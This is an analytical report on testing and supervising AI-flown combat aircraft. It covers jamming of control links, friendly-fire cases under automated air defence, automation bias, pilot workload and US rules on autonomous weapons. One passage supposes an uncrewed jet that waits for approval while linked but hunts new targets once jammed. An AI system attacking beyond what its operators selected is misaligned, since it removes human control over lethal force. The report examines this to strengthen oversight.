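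The contest is therefore better evidence that AI can beat a remote pilot than that it can beat one in a cockpit. Small drones are also cheap and carry nobody, so both sides could take risks that a fighter pilot would refuse. A single win is weak evidence of skill, because an agent only as good as its opponent would win half the time.

### From shared data to an infrared sensor

The X-62A's agents had an important advantage over the F-16 pilot in the dogfights. According to Search, the F-16 supplied all the data the agent needed about it in a list of fewer than 100 numbers, while the human pilot had to find the X-62A and judge its movements. An even fight despite this advantage suggests that the AI might have struggled with only its own sensors.

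No enemy would share this data, and real sensors can be wrong. Search notes that radar warning receivers can report threats that are not there and that infrared sensors may lose a target that doesn't stand out against the sky.

In April 2026, the Test Pilot School tested an AI agent with a real sensor in a programme called HAVE HEAT. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, which finds and tracks aircraft by their heat. The pod tracked a T-38, a piloted jet trainer, and sent the data to the agent, which flew the X-62A into position for an attack. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*).

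Ryan gives the number of intercepts completed but not the number attempted, so the success rate is unknown. Ryan also does not say whether the T-38's pilot tried to escape. An aircraft that flies straight is much easier to intercept than one that turns hard or hides in cloud.

The tests are good evidence that an AI agent can fly using live data from a real sensor, but weaker evidence that it can do so reliably against an enemy. Ron Fehlen, an executive at Lockheed, which made the pod and the agents, said the tests showed that AI can dependably turn sensor data into action on "an operational combat aircraft", according to AIN's *USAF Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercepts* (2026). But the X-62A is a one-off test aircraft, and the action was flying into position, not firing.

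Infrared sensors matter for human control because radio jamming does not affect them. A jet that relies on a distant radar can do little when its link fails, but one with its own infrared sensor can keep tracking a target and may need the link only for a person's approval. As sensors improve, jets will be able to do more without a link, and the rule requiring that approval will increasingly be what keeps a jammed jet from attacking.

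The school also ran HAVE HOLIDAYS, a programme in which engineers put another company's agent into the X-62A and tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Such rules would have been useful on the CCA flight in which Search had to correct an inappropriate turn. Onboard software can enforce a boundary even when the operator's commands cannot reach the aircraft, as long as it can determine the aircraft's position.

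Without satellite navigation, the aircraft may not stay inside its area. Its estimate of its position can drift by 0.8 nautical miles (1.5 kilometres) an hour or more, according to Search, so after two hours it could be three kilometres outside.

### F-16s with a switch for AI

The X-62A is a single aircraft, so the Air Force and DARPA have converted a group of ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. Engineers added a kit that lets AI operate the flight controls and sensors without any change to the jet's core software. The pilot flips a switch to move between human and AI control. According to DARPA, an AI agent was flying one of these jets in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida by July 2026. DARPA did not mention an opponent or a combat result in its announcement.

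DARPA describes the flights as "human-on-the-loop", which here means that the VENOM pilot sits in the cockpit and can retake control by hand, even under jamming. A supervisor's veto over the weapons of an uncrewed jet such as a CCA is different, because it would have to be sent over a data link that can be jammed. VENOM can therefore test how well people notice an agent's mistakes, but not whether they could correct them from another aircraft.

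DARPA plans to use the F-16s in a programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which will test groups of aircraft in combat beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in modern war and how far people could trust it.

### Long-range combat in Sweden

Sweden has tested an AI agent in simulated beyond-visual-range combat against a crewed opponent. Centaur, made by the German company Helsing, first flew on Saab's Gripen E fighter on 28 May 2025. On its third flight, on 3 June, it faced a crewed Gripen D. The Gripen E's sensors tracked the opponent, and Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to its pilot when to fire a simulated missile, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025).

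Nordic Defence Sector's *Saab och Helsing genomför testflygning med AI* reports that the person in the AI-flown jet served as a safety pilot, ready to take over. Centaur could recommend a shot, but the safety pilot decided whether to fire.

Both jets also received target data from an airborne early-warning aircraft, which carries a large radar and helps direct other aircraft. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs switched off this command-and-control data to see how well Centaur coped. Those runs were the closest any of these tests came to a jammed link, but Centaur's own sensors kept working and its human supervisor was still in the cockpit.

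In its announcement, Saab (2025) gave no score and did not report how much worse Centaur did without the outside data. The size of that drop would be especially useful because it would indicate how much a jammed jet could still do with its own sensors. Saab test pilot Marcus Wandt said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an opponent with AI support, but that some pilots would still have a chance. Saab sells the Gripen, so its staff have a commercial reason to sound confident, but Wandt stopped well short of claiming that Centaur always won.

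Preparing for the flights took only about six months. Antoine Bordes, a Helsing executive, said Centaur had gained the equivalent of around 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours of simulation.

In November 2026 Saab announced that it had also developed its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab had been flying them on the Gripen E for about two years. The agents performed tasks such as assessing an area, keeping an enemy out of it and judging the damage from an attack. According to Halldale, one controlled the aircraft in combat scenarios beyond visual range. Neither account names an opponent or gives a score.

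Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, said the agents were ready for operational use and that the delay depended on how soon the Swedish customer could absorb them. He thought this might take months, or less than ten years. An agent has to meet a lower standard to run on a fighter than to fight with it. The Gripen E separates its mission software from its flight-critical software, which makes it much easier to install a new agent safely but does not improve the agent's tactical choices.

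Saab is also giving its agents more practice. AIN reports that a new computing centre can simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the time older computers took to simulate it 1,200 times. The extra practice should help an agent find good tactics for the simulated world, but it will not correct a mistake in the simulator, such as a wrong missile range.

### Two uncrewed jets together

On 26 October 2026 two FQ-44A Furies flew over a test range in Nevada using Hivemind, AI software made by Shield AI. *FQ-44A Fury* (Karaiosifidis, 2026) reports that they flew in formation and carried out coordinated manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range. The article's headline calls this dogfighting, which usually means much closer combat. An AI-generated summary published with the article adds that an operator on the ground gave general instructions without guiding the jets continuously.

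An enemy can also try to jam the link between two coordinating jets, but this link is harder to jam because the jets are close together. With the jammer and radio from the earlier worked example, two jets five kilometres apart would face a jamming-to-signal ratio of 0.5, so the signal would be stronger than the jamming even before any processing gain. For a controller 200 kilometres away, the ratio is 800.

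A jammer could therefore cut both jets off from their controller while leaving them able to share targets, divide tasks and cover each other without human supervision. If their rules allowed an attack under those conditions, a mistaken identification by one jet could spread to the other. To prevent this, an air force has to apply the lost-link rules to the group as well as to each aircraft, so that a message from another jet never counts as human approval.

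### Who approves a missile shot

The AI-flown F-16s and Gripens fired only simulated weapons. Uncrewed jets have fired real ones, but those tests were mainly meant to check the aircraft and the missile.

Before the Fury fired a missile in July 2026, the Air Force flew the aircraft with inert missiles and checked its data link with the weapon. *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the missile fired in July appears to have carried a live warhead. It was launched from a rail under the wing. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Vengeance fired its missile from an internal bay in November, over the China Lake range in California. Carrying missiles internally makes an aircraft harder to detect on radar.

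In July, an operator ordered the Fury to engage. Rogoway reports that the Vengeance's earlier flights with inert missiles also checked that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. These flights were consistent with the Air Force's promise to leave every weapon release to a person, but they were a weak test of it because the operators had every reason to approve a planned shot over an empty range.

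Testers can program digital targets, like those in both CCA shots, to turn or imitate jamming, but the published accounts don't mention either. The tests could still show whether the missile left the aircraft cleanly and whether the commands worked.

Anduril, which makes the Fury, called the July shot an "end-to-end, beyond-line-of-sight strike". This may mean that the operator was too far away for a direct radio link and used a satellite or relay instead. If so, the test would not have met the requirement Kendall described in 2024, that an armed CCA have a direct, line-of-sight link to its controller.

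Turkey's Kizilelma and Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat fired radar-guided missiles in late 2025, before either American CCA did. The Kizilelma shot down an aerial target, which tests a missile more completely than a digital target does. Such a test is still much easier than combat, because everyone on the range knows in advance which aircraft is the target.

The US Air Force awarded production contracts for the CCAs in June 2026, two months after a YFQ-42A crashed and a month before either type had fired a missile. Its 2027 budget request includes $996.5 million for the programme and another $150 million for advance procurement, according to DefenseScoop. Buying early gets aircraft to pilots sooner, and an uncrewed jet can crash without killing anyone. But if later tests reveal a serious weakness in the data link or the lost-link rules, the Air Force may have to fix it on aircraft it has already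 bought.

### Free combat under jamming

The public accounts of these flights do not describe any test in which heavy jamming cut an AI-flown jet off from its controller while it fought a human pilot who was free to use any tactic. In such a test, the jet would need to find and identify its opponent with its own sensors, defend itself, and follow its weapons rules without help. The flights so far have mostly kept these problems separate.

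Testing an uncrewed jet against a human pilot while its link is jammed would be dangerous. On the X-62A, a safety pilot can switch off the agent by hand. An uncrewed jet with a jammed link would have to avoid the human pilot's jet by itself, at closing speeds that leave a second or two to correct a mistake. Testers could reduce the risk by keeping the two jets at different altitudes, or by telling the agent that the link has failed while they keep a backup link for emergencies. The second method would test the agent's decisions fairly well, but not whether the main link could survive real jamming.

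Air forces may have run tests like these without publishing the results. Enemies could learn from published results how the aircraft behaves when jammed. Secret's unit in Ukraine could learn this about Russian drones only by watching them. Secrecy would hide both failures and successes, so the lack of published results is not evidence of either.

Planned work addresses some of these gaps. According to Search, DARPA's next programme will study groups of agents that have incomplete and uncertain information. According to Ryan, the X-62A is due to receive a radar and modern network communications, which would let testers study an agent that combines data from several sensors.

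Four of the first CCAs are now undergoing their largest evaluations so far, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* (2026). Both types of CCA are also due to fly in December 2026 in Emerald Flag, an Air Force exercise meant to help bring them into service. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Air Force would not comment on its test plans or desired results, but would "provide limited details" afterwards.

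## How well people supervise automatic weapons

A pilot who orders a Fury to fire at a digital target has a working link, plenty of warning and no doubt about what the target is. A supervisor in combat may have a working link but little warning and no certainty about the target. Air-defence crews on land and at sea have supervised partly automatic weapons for decades, and official inquiries have reconstructed some of their worst mistakes in detail. Jamming did not cut a crew off from its own weapon in any of these cases.

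### Two aircraft lost to Patriot

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, software classifies them, and operators in a control station see the results on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the launch, so a human is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is "on the loop".

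In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that crews were initially instructed not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles left crews too little time to operate any other way, and afterwards the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

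On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado began its descent on the way back to its base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched the Patriot software's description of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. That description was very broad because it covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

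The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the missile battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply, so they fired, and the missile killed both men aboard. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

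Patriot's software already counted silence as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so the missing reply gave the crew less confirmation than it seemed to. A wider view of the airspace might have helped more, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had to talk to headquarters through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

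Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. Accounts differ, but according to Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted its command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then reported a missile too. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

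Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before any launch. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none and locked on to the F/A-18.

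If Central Command is right, people approved an attack on bad evidence, whereas if Hawley is right, the officer approved it unintentionally, through a safeguard that commanders had added days earlier. Either way, a person with a working connection to the launchers was in a position to stop the attack.

### Rare errors and rarer enemies

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against enemy missiles. Crews engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, and none did damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

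At that ratio, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false. Patriot wrongly attacked only about one friendly sortie in 20,000, but because American batteries fired on just 11 targets, two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements. If the software had instead mistaken one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have faced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong four times out of five. An uncrewed fighter would have the same problem wherever friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy targets.

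The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over each battery, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also wanted better IFF, which had performed poorly in exercises for years, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) quotes the board's full, classified report as also recommending that Patriot move towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy.

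The US Air Force, which had overall control of air defence, had already gone further after the F/A-18's loss by barring Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The crews fired no more missiles in that war. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for such permission to be practical, so the rule protected friendly aircraft partly by giving up defence against ballistic missiles. By luck, Iraq fired no more of them.

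### When people made the mistake

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined a powerful radar with computers that tracked many aircraft at once, but it could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to judge that themselves.

The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A sailor reported a military IFF reply and identified the aircraft as an F-14 fighter. The reply may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still picking up signals from the airfield after the airliner had left. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the first identification.

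In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing and his own console showed this. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis had recorded accurate data throughout. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress expects an attack and misreads or rejects whatever doesn't fit.

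The senior air-defence officer passed these reports to the captain without checking the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything," he told investigators, and said he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Captain Will Rogers had earlier declined to fire at 20 miles because no radar emissions from the aircraft confirmed that it was an F-14, but the crew did not use the extra time to correct the error. Rogers gave the order when the airliner was about nine miles away. Seven minutes had passed since the ship first detected it, but he had less than a minute to decide.

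The reviewing commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any one report had been decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship and had not answered warnings.

The Vincennes case is a good reason not to assume that a person's judgement makes an attack safer. The ship's officers trusted colleagues whose reports contradicted the computer's correct data, whereas the Patriot crews trusted a computer's wrong classification. An automatic altitude check could have caught the petty officer's error, but it would not have established whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter.

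Crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target after both crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a ship's crew who wrongly believed that all friendly aircraft had landed and that IFF and the Link 16 data link were working properly. Both systems had been failing for weeks. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch took almost five minutes to give the order to hold fire.

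During the Iran war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). The pilot ejected safely. Investigators have not yet explained the December mistake, so it is too early to attribute it to people or to software. It is fair to compare a supervised uncrewed jet with this human record rather than with a pilot who never misidentifies anyone.

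### An experiment on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2007 study, Hawley partly blames it for the Patriot shootdowns. Unlike an accident inquiry, an experiment can repeat the same situation with a different source of advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more rounds with some or all of the aircraft's features hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

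In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. They switched most often for the human when advisers were described as well tested, but more often for the AI when advisers were described as still in training. This is a concern for a programme like the CCA, whose pilots will use software that engineers keep revising.

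The chance of switching after AI advice also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for those with the least, peaked at 25% for those with a modest background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short introductory course could make pilots rely on software more until they learned its limits through longer experience. But the study compared different people at one time and did not train anyone. The figure for the most experienced group is also uncertain, because few participants came near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

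Switching is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 right in practice, or 53%, barely better than chance. A person who is right 53% of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 90% of the time, although nobody told the participants how accurate their adviser was. The study is better evidence of who defers to AI than of how often deferring causes harm. Trained pilots would probably identify aircraft far better, and they would know that a wrong answer could kill someone.

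### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

Suppose a pilot supervises four uncrewed jets, and each needs a 15-second decision once a minute. The share of the pilot's time that this takes is:

busy share = number of aircraft × seconds per decision ÷ seconds between decisions

Supervising four aircraft takes 4 × 15 ÷ 60, or 100%, of the pilot's time. That leaves none to fly their own jet, look for threats or talk to anyone.

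Three aircraft leave a quarter of each minute free, but requests don't arrive in neat turns. If they arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average delay before the pilot can start on one:

average wait = busy share × decision time ÷ (2 × (1 − busy share))

The wait is 7.5 seconds with two aircraft and 22.5 seconds with three. With three, the decision takes another 15 seconds, so the pilot would answer after 37.5 seconds. In that time, two jets closing at 600 metres a second would get 22.5 kilometres nearer to each other.

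Delays are likely to be longer in combat than when requests arrive at random, because an enemy formation can prompt every aircraft to request approval at once. In the earlier example of jets approaching from 60 kilometres, a person had about 67 seconds to approve a shot at 20 kilometres. If four requests arrive together, the pilot answers the last one after 60 seconds, just in time. If flying their own jet takes a third of the pilot's attention, the last answer comes after 90 seconds, which is too late.

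A laboratory study by Cummings and Guerlain (2007) suggests that people perform worse well before they are fully busy. The researchers had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly at 16 missiles, and the researchers proposed that people be busy no more than about 70% of the time. By that standard, the pilot in the example could supervise two jets but not three. The Navy participants sat at a desk and had no aircraft to fly.

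Flight tests have not settled how many drones one pilot can control. The U.S. Air Force announced in 2025 that the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones in a combat training scenario, but it gave no workload measurements. Search estimates that a pilot rushing to intercept an enemy might manage only one command every five minutes, while the four aircraft in the example would need 20 decisions in that time.

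Designers can cut the workload by having the aircraft request decisions less often. If each jet needed one decision every five minutes, the pilot would be busy only 20% of the time. But each decision must then cover more. For example, the pilot would authorize attacks on any fighter that enters an area, rather than on one specific aircraft, and the software would choose the individual targets. A claim that one pilot can supervise six or eight jets therefore means little without a list of the decisions the pilot still makes.

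### Measuring trust in the air

Pilots supervising an AI agent need to check it often enough to catch its mistakes but still have time for other tasks. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, DARPA tried to measure how much pilots check the agent. In tests that the agency described in 2021, a pilot sat in the back of an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa and worked on a battle-management task while the aircraft manoeuvred. A safety pilot in front moved the controls as an AI agent directed, so it seemed to the pilot in the back that the AI was flying.

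Sensors recorded the pilot's physical responses and gaze. Frequent glances outside suggested that the pilot was checking on the AI, while steady attention to the task suggested trust. DARPA's announcement included no scores. The method has a clear advantage over a questionnaire, because a pilot may claim to trust the AI and still keep glancing outside. It doesn't show whether the trust is deserved, because a calm pilot who ignores the AI would look the same whether the AI was working well or failing.

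To find out how well pilots catch errors, testers would have to introduce faults and record how quickly pilots notice them while supervising a realistic number of aircraft. Two people aboard the X-62A watched the AI fly that one jet, while a CCA pilot may watch several aircraft from outside. The rarity of takeovers on the X-62A is therefore weak evidence of how often a single, busy pilot would miss an error.

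Trust can also spread from one task to another. Hawley argues that crews should build trust through experience, separately for each kind of situation. The Army did not have its Patriot crews do this. They had good reason to trust the system against ballistic missiles, and they carried that trust over to how it classified everything else. DARPA's plan to win pilots' confidence through dogfights carries a similar risk, since dogfights don't test identification.

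### Routine approvals and late vetoes

If a pilot is too busy to respond to a proposed attack, the attack doesn't happen when the system needs the pilot's approval (a human in the loop), but it does when the system proceeds unless the pilot objects (a human on the loop). Suppose the software proposes 100 attacks, two of them mistaken, and the pilot has time to examine only 60 but catches every mistake among those. With a human in the loop, the other 40 don't happen, so the air force makes no mistaken attacks but loses about 39 valid ones. With a human on the loop, all 40 happen, and on average 0.8 of them will be mistaken.

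This advantage disappears if the pilot approves the remaining 40 without checking them. When 98 requests out of 100 are sound, approving everything soon feels safe, and the pilot gets little practice at refusing. Requiring approval protects people only if the pilot is willing to refuse requests, even if that means missing an opportunity.

The Patriot crew and Captain Rogers were not willing to wait, because they believed they could die if they did. The supervisor of an uncrewed jet is under less pressure to act quickly, since nobody aboard will die if approval comes too late. The pressure increases when the jet's missiles are protecting a crewed fighter, perhaps the one the supervisor is flying.

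Vetoing is harder than approving because the supervisor has to notice a problem without being asked, work out what is wrong and act before the deadline. If the decision takes 15 seconds and the software allows 10, the supervisor can't veto in time. Hawley writes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring, and quotes the general who asked for a study of the Patriot losses: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Patriot operators could abort a missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not done so in the F/A-18's case, but Hawley considered that judgment hindsight. In the Gettysburg's case, word of a possible mistake spread quickly, but the delay before anyone ordered a halt was longer than most missile flights.

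On this evidence, requiring operators to approve attacks is safer when the target is an aircraft with people aboard. Letting them veto attacks makes more sense against a mass of incoming missiles, where mistaken targets are unlikely to carry people and a delay could be fatal. Even Hawley, after decades of warnings, accepts that operators who intervened too often in such an attack could be overwhelmed.

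### Training, displays and narrow limits

Defenders of human supervision can argue that Patriot crews failed because the Army trained them badly. The Army admitted in a briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let officers' skill at keeping track of aircraft "atrophy" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Army investigators also criticised rote drills, and the Defense Science Board wanted crews to practise on confusing scenarios that included surprises. An air force could train CCA pilots in the same way by adding unannounced false requests to exercises, so that pilots got used to refusing them.

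Such reforms have had mixed results, and good training works only as long as an organisation keeps it up. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot operators to question the system's classifications and has added scenarios like the two shootdowns. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that soldiers still moved to other jobs before mastering this one, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the planned scenario. The Gettysburg's crew had also trained with their carrier group, but the ship and its carrier spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart.

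Displays are easier to fix. After the Vincennes shootdown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so that officers would not have to work it out from changing numbers on another display. A CCA pilot's screen could similarly show why the software thinks a contact is hostile, and mark which evidence comes from an independent sensor. The crew that fired on the Tornado might have hesitated if the symbol had come with a note that the software had matched the aircraft to a worldwide list of missiles. However, a pilot with 15 seconds cannot read much explanation.

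Narrow limits on where a weapon can attack and what it can target are the safeguards that depend least on anyone's alertness. The British inquiry concluded that Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that planners could have considered the batteries' fields of fire when routing returning aircraft. Either change might have saved the Tornado, even with the same crew, faulty transponder and one minute to decide. An air force could bar a CCA from attacking in corridors used by friendly or civilian aircraft and require two independent kinds of identification elsewhere.

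An enemy who discovers these limits can exploit them, for instance by flying along a protected corridor, and commanders will be tempted to widen them once they start losing aircraft. The people who set the limits also need to know where friendly aircraft will be, and the planners in 2003 did not coordinate well enough to know this even within one coalition.

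## What national rules require when the link is lost

An air force can prevent some of a jammed aircraft's mistakes by limiting in advance where and what the aircraft may attack. The main American rules on such limits are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The first edition, from 2012, restricted what an armed uncrewed aircraft could do when its communications failed. The 2023 edition omits that rule, so what such an aircraft may do after losing contact now depends mostly on how officials classify it.

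### Three classes of weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Some of these systems are operator-supervised, or "human on the loop", and are designed to let an operator step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

A semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", weapon is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for, track, identify and rank targets, and choose when to fire.

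A specific group can be "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", but it cannot be every aircraft of one type. A pilot who tells a CCA to attack the two jets ahead has therefore selected a target. If a CCA can carry out an order to attack any Su-35 fighter in a stretch of sky, it is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, because the pilot has not selected a target. A CCA that fires within what General White called "pilot-defined parameters" is semi-autonomous only if those parameters specify particular aircraft.

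The directive does not ban any of these weapons, but it requires designers to make sure that the people using them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the glossary does not define. A commander could arguably exercise that judgment before take-off, by choosing the area and the kind of target. In an article for War on the Rocks, one official who helped write the 2023 edition calls it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop when a weapon uses force.

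### The rule that disappeared

The Department of Defense's 2012 rule required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft and other uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon attacked only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A jammed aircraft could therefore finish an attack its pilot had approved but not start a new one.

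The nearest equivalent in the 2023 edition is a general rule that a weapon must complete an attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. A jammed aircraft can't get that input, so it would have to end the attack if it couldn't stay within those limits. The rule does not apply just because the link is lost, so an aircraft that can still meet the limits may carry on.

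The directive also requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and its list of possible causes includes jamming and degraded communications. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the list carries over from the 2012 version. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels", not avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Dropping the 2012 rule may have changed little. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the new edition "not a major policy change". The drafters may have thought the rule redundant, because an aircraft built to attack new targets whenever it is jammed doesn't fit the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon anyway.

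The old wording was easier to test, though, because an engineer could cut the link, present a new target and check that the aircraft did not fire. The current definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to attack, so testers now have to derive a lost-link test from the broader requirement that weapons work as expected against enemy countermeasures.

### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

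The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before it enters service, tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A modified weapon needs a new review if its software, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A new jamming method could in principle trigger such a review. In a war that changes as fast as Ukraine's, it would be hard to repeat reviews often enough to keep up.

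The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Members of the U.S. Congress have drafted a provision that would require the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with its reason and expected duration.

Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, and the list grew in 2023.

| Use | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous attack | Exempt, with the lost-communications rule for uncrewed platforms | Exempt if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
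| Supervised defence of crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles | Exempt if the weapon is on board | Exempt if the weapon is on board or connected by a network |
| Supervised defence of uncrewed aircraft, ships and vehicles | Not exempt | Exempt |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming | Exempt | Exempt |

An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still has to go through the ordinary purchasing process and meet the rules on human judgment, testing and the law of war.

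A CCA that waits for approval while its link works but hunts for new targets when jammed would need the full review, because hunting fits none of the exemptions. Outsiders cannot easily find out whether any CCA has such a mode. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were subject to the review.

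### Four decisions for a jammed CCA

Suppose the pilot of a crewed fighter approves an attack by an accompanying CCA on two particular enemy jets, and jamming then cuts the CCA's link. The CCA may still attack those jets, because an operator selected them and the directive does not cancel the approval when the link is lost. It must stop if it can no longer finish within the time and area the pilot intended. The directive gives no figures for these limits, so engineers have to turn the pilot's intention into a timer and a boundary. It also does not specify what the CCA should do if one of the two jets turns away and joins three others.

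The directive treats a missile that finds its target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the selected target is the only one in view when the missile's seeker switches on. But during jamming, the pilot cannot warn the CCA that a friendly aircraft has flown into the seeker's view.

If a new enemy fighter appears after the link is lost, a semi-autonomous CCA is not allowed to attack it, no matter how high the software's confidence in the identification, because no operator has selected it. The directive allows the attack only if senior Pentagon officials have approved an autonomous mode and the commander has chosen to use it. That approval may have been given years earlier.

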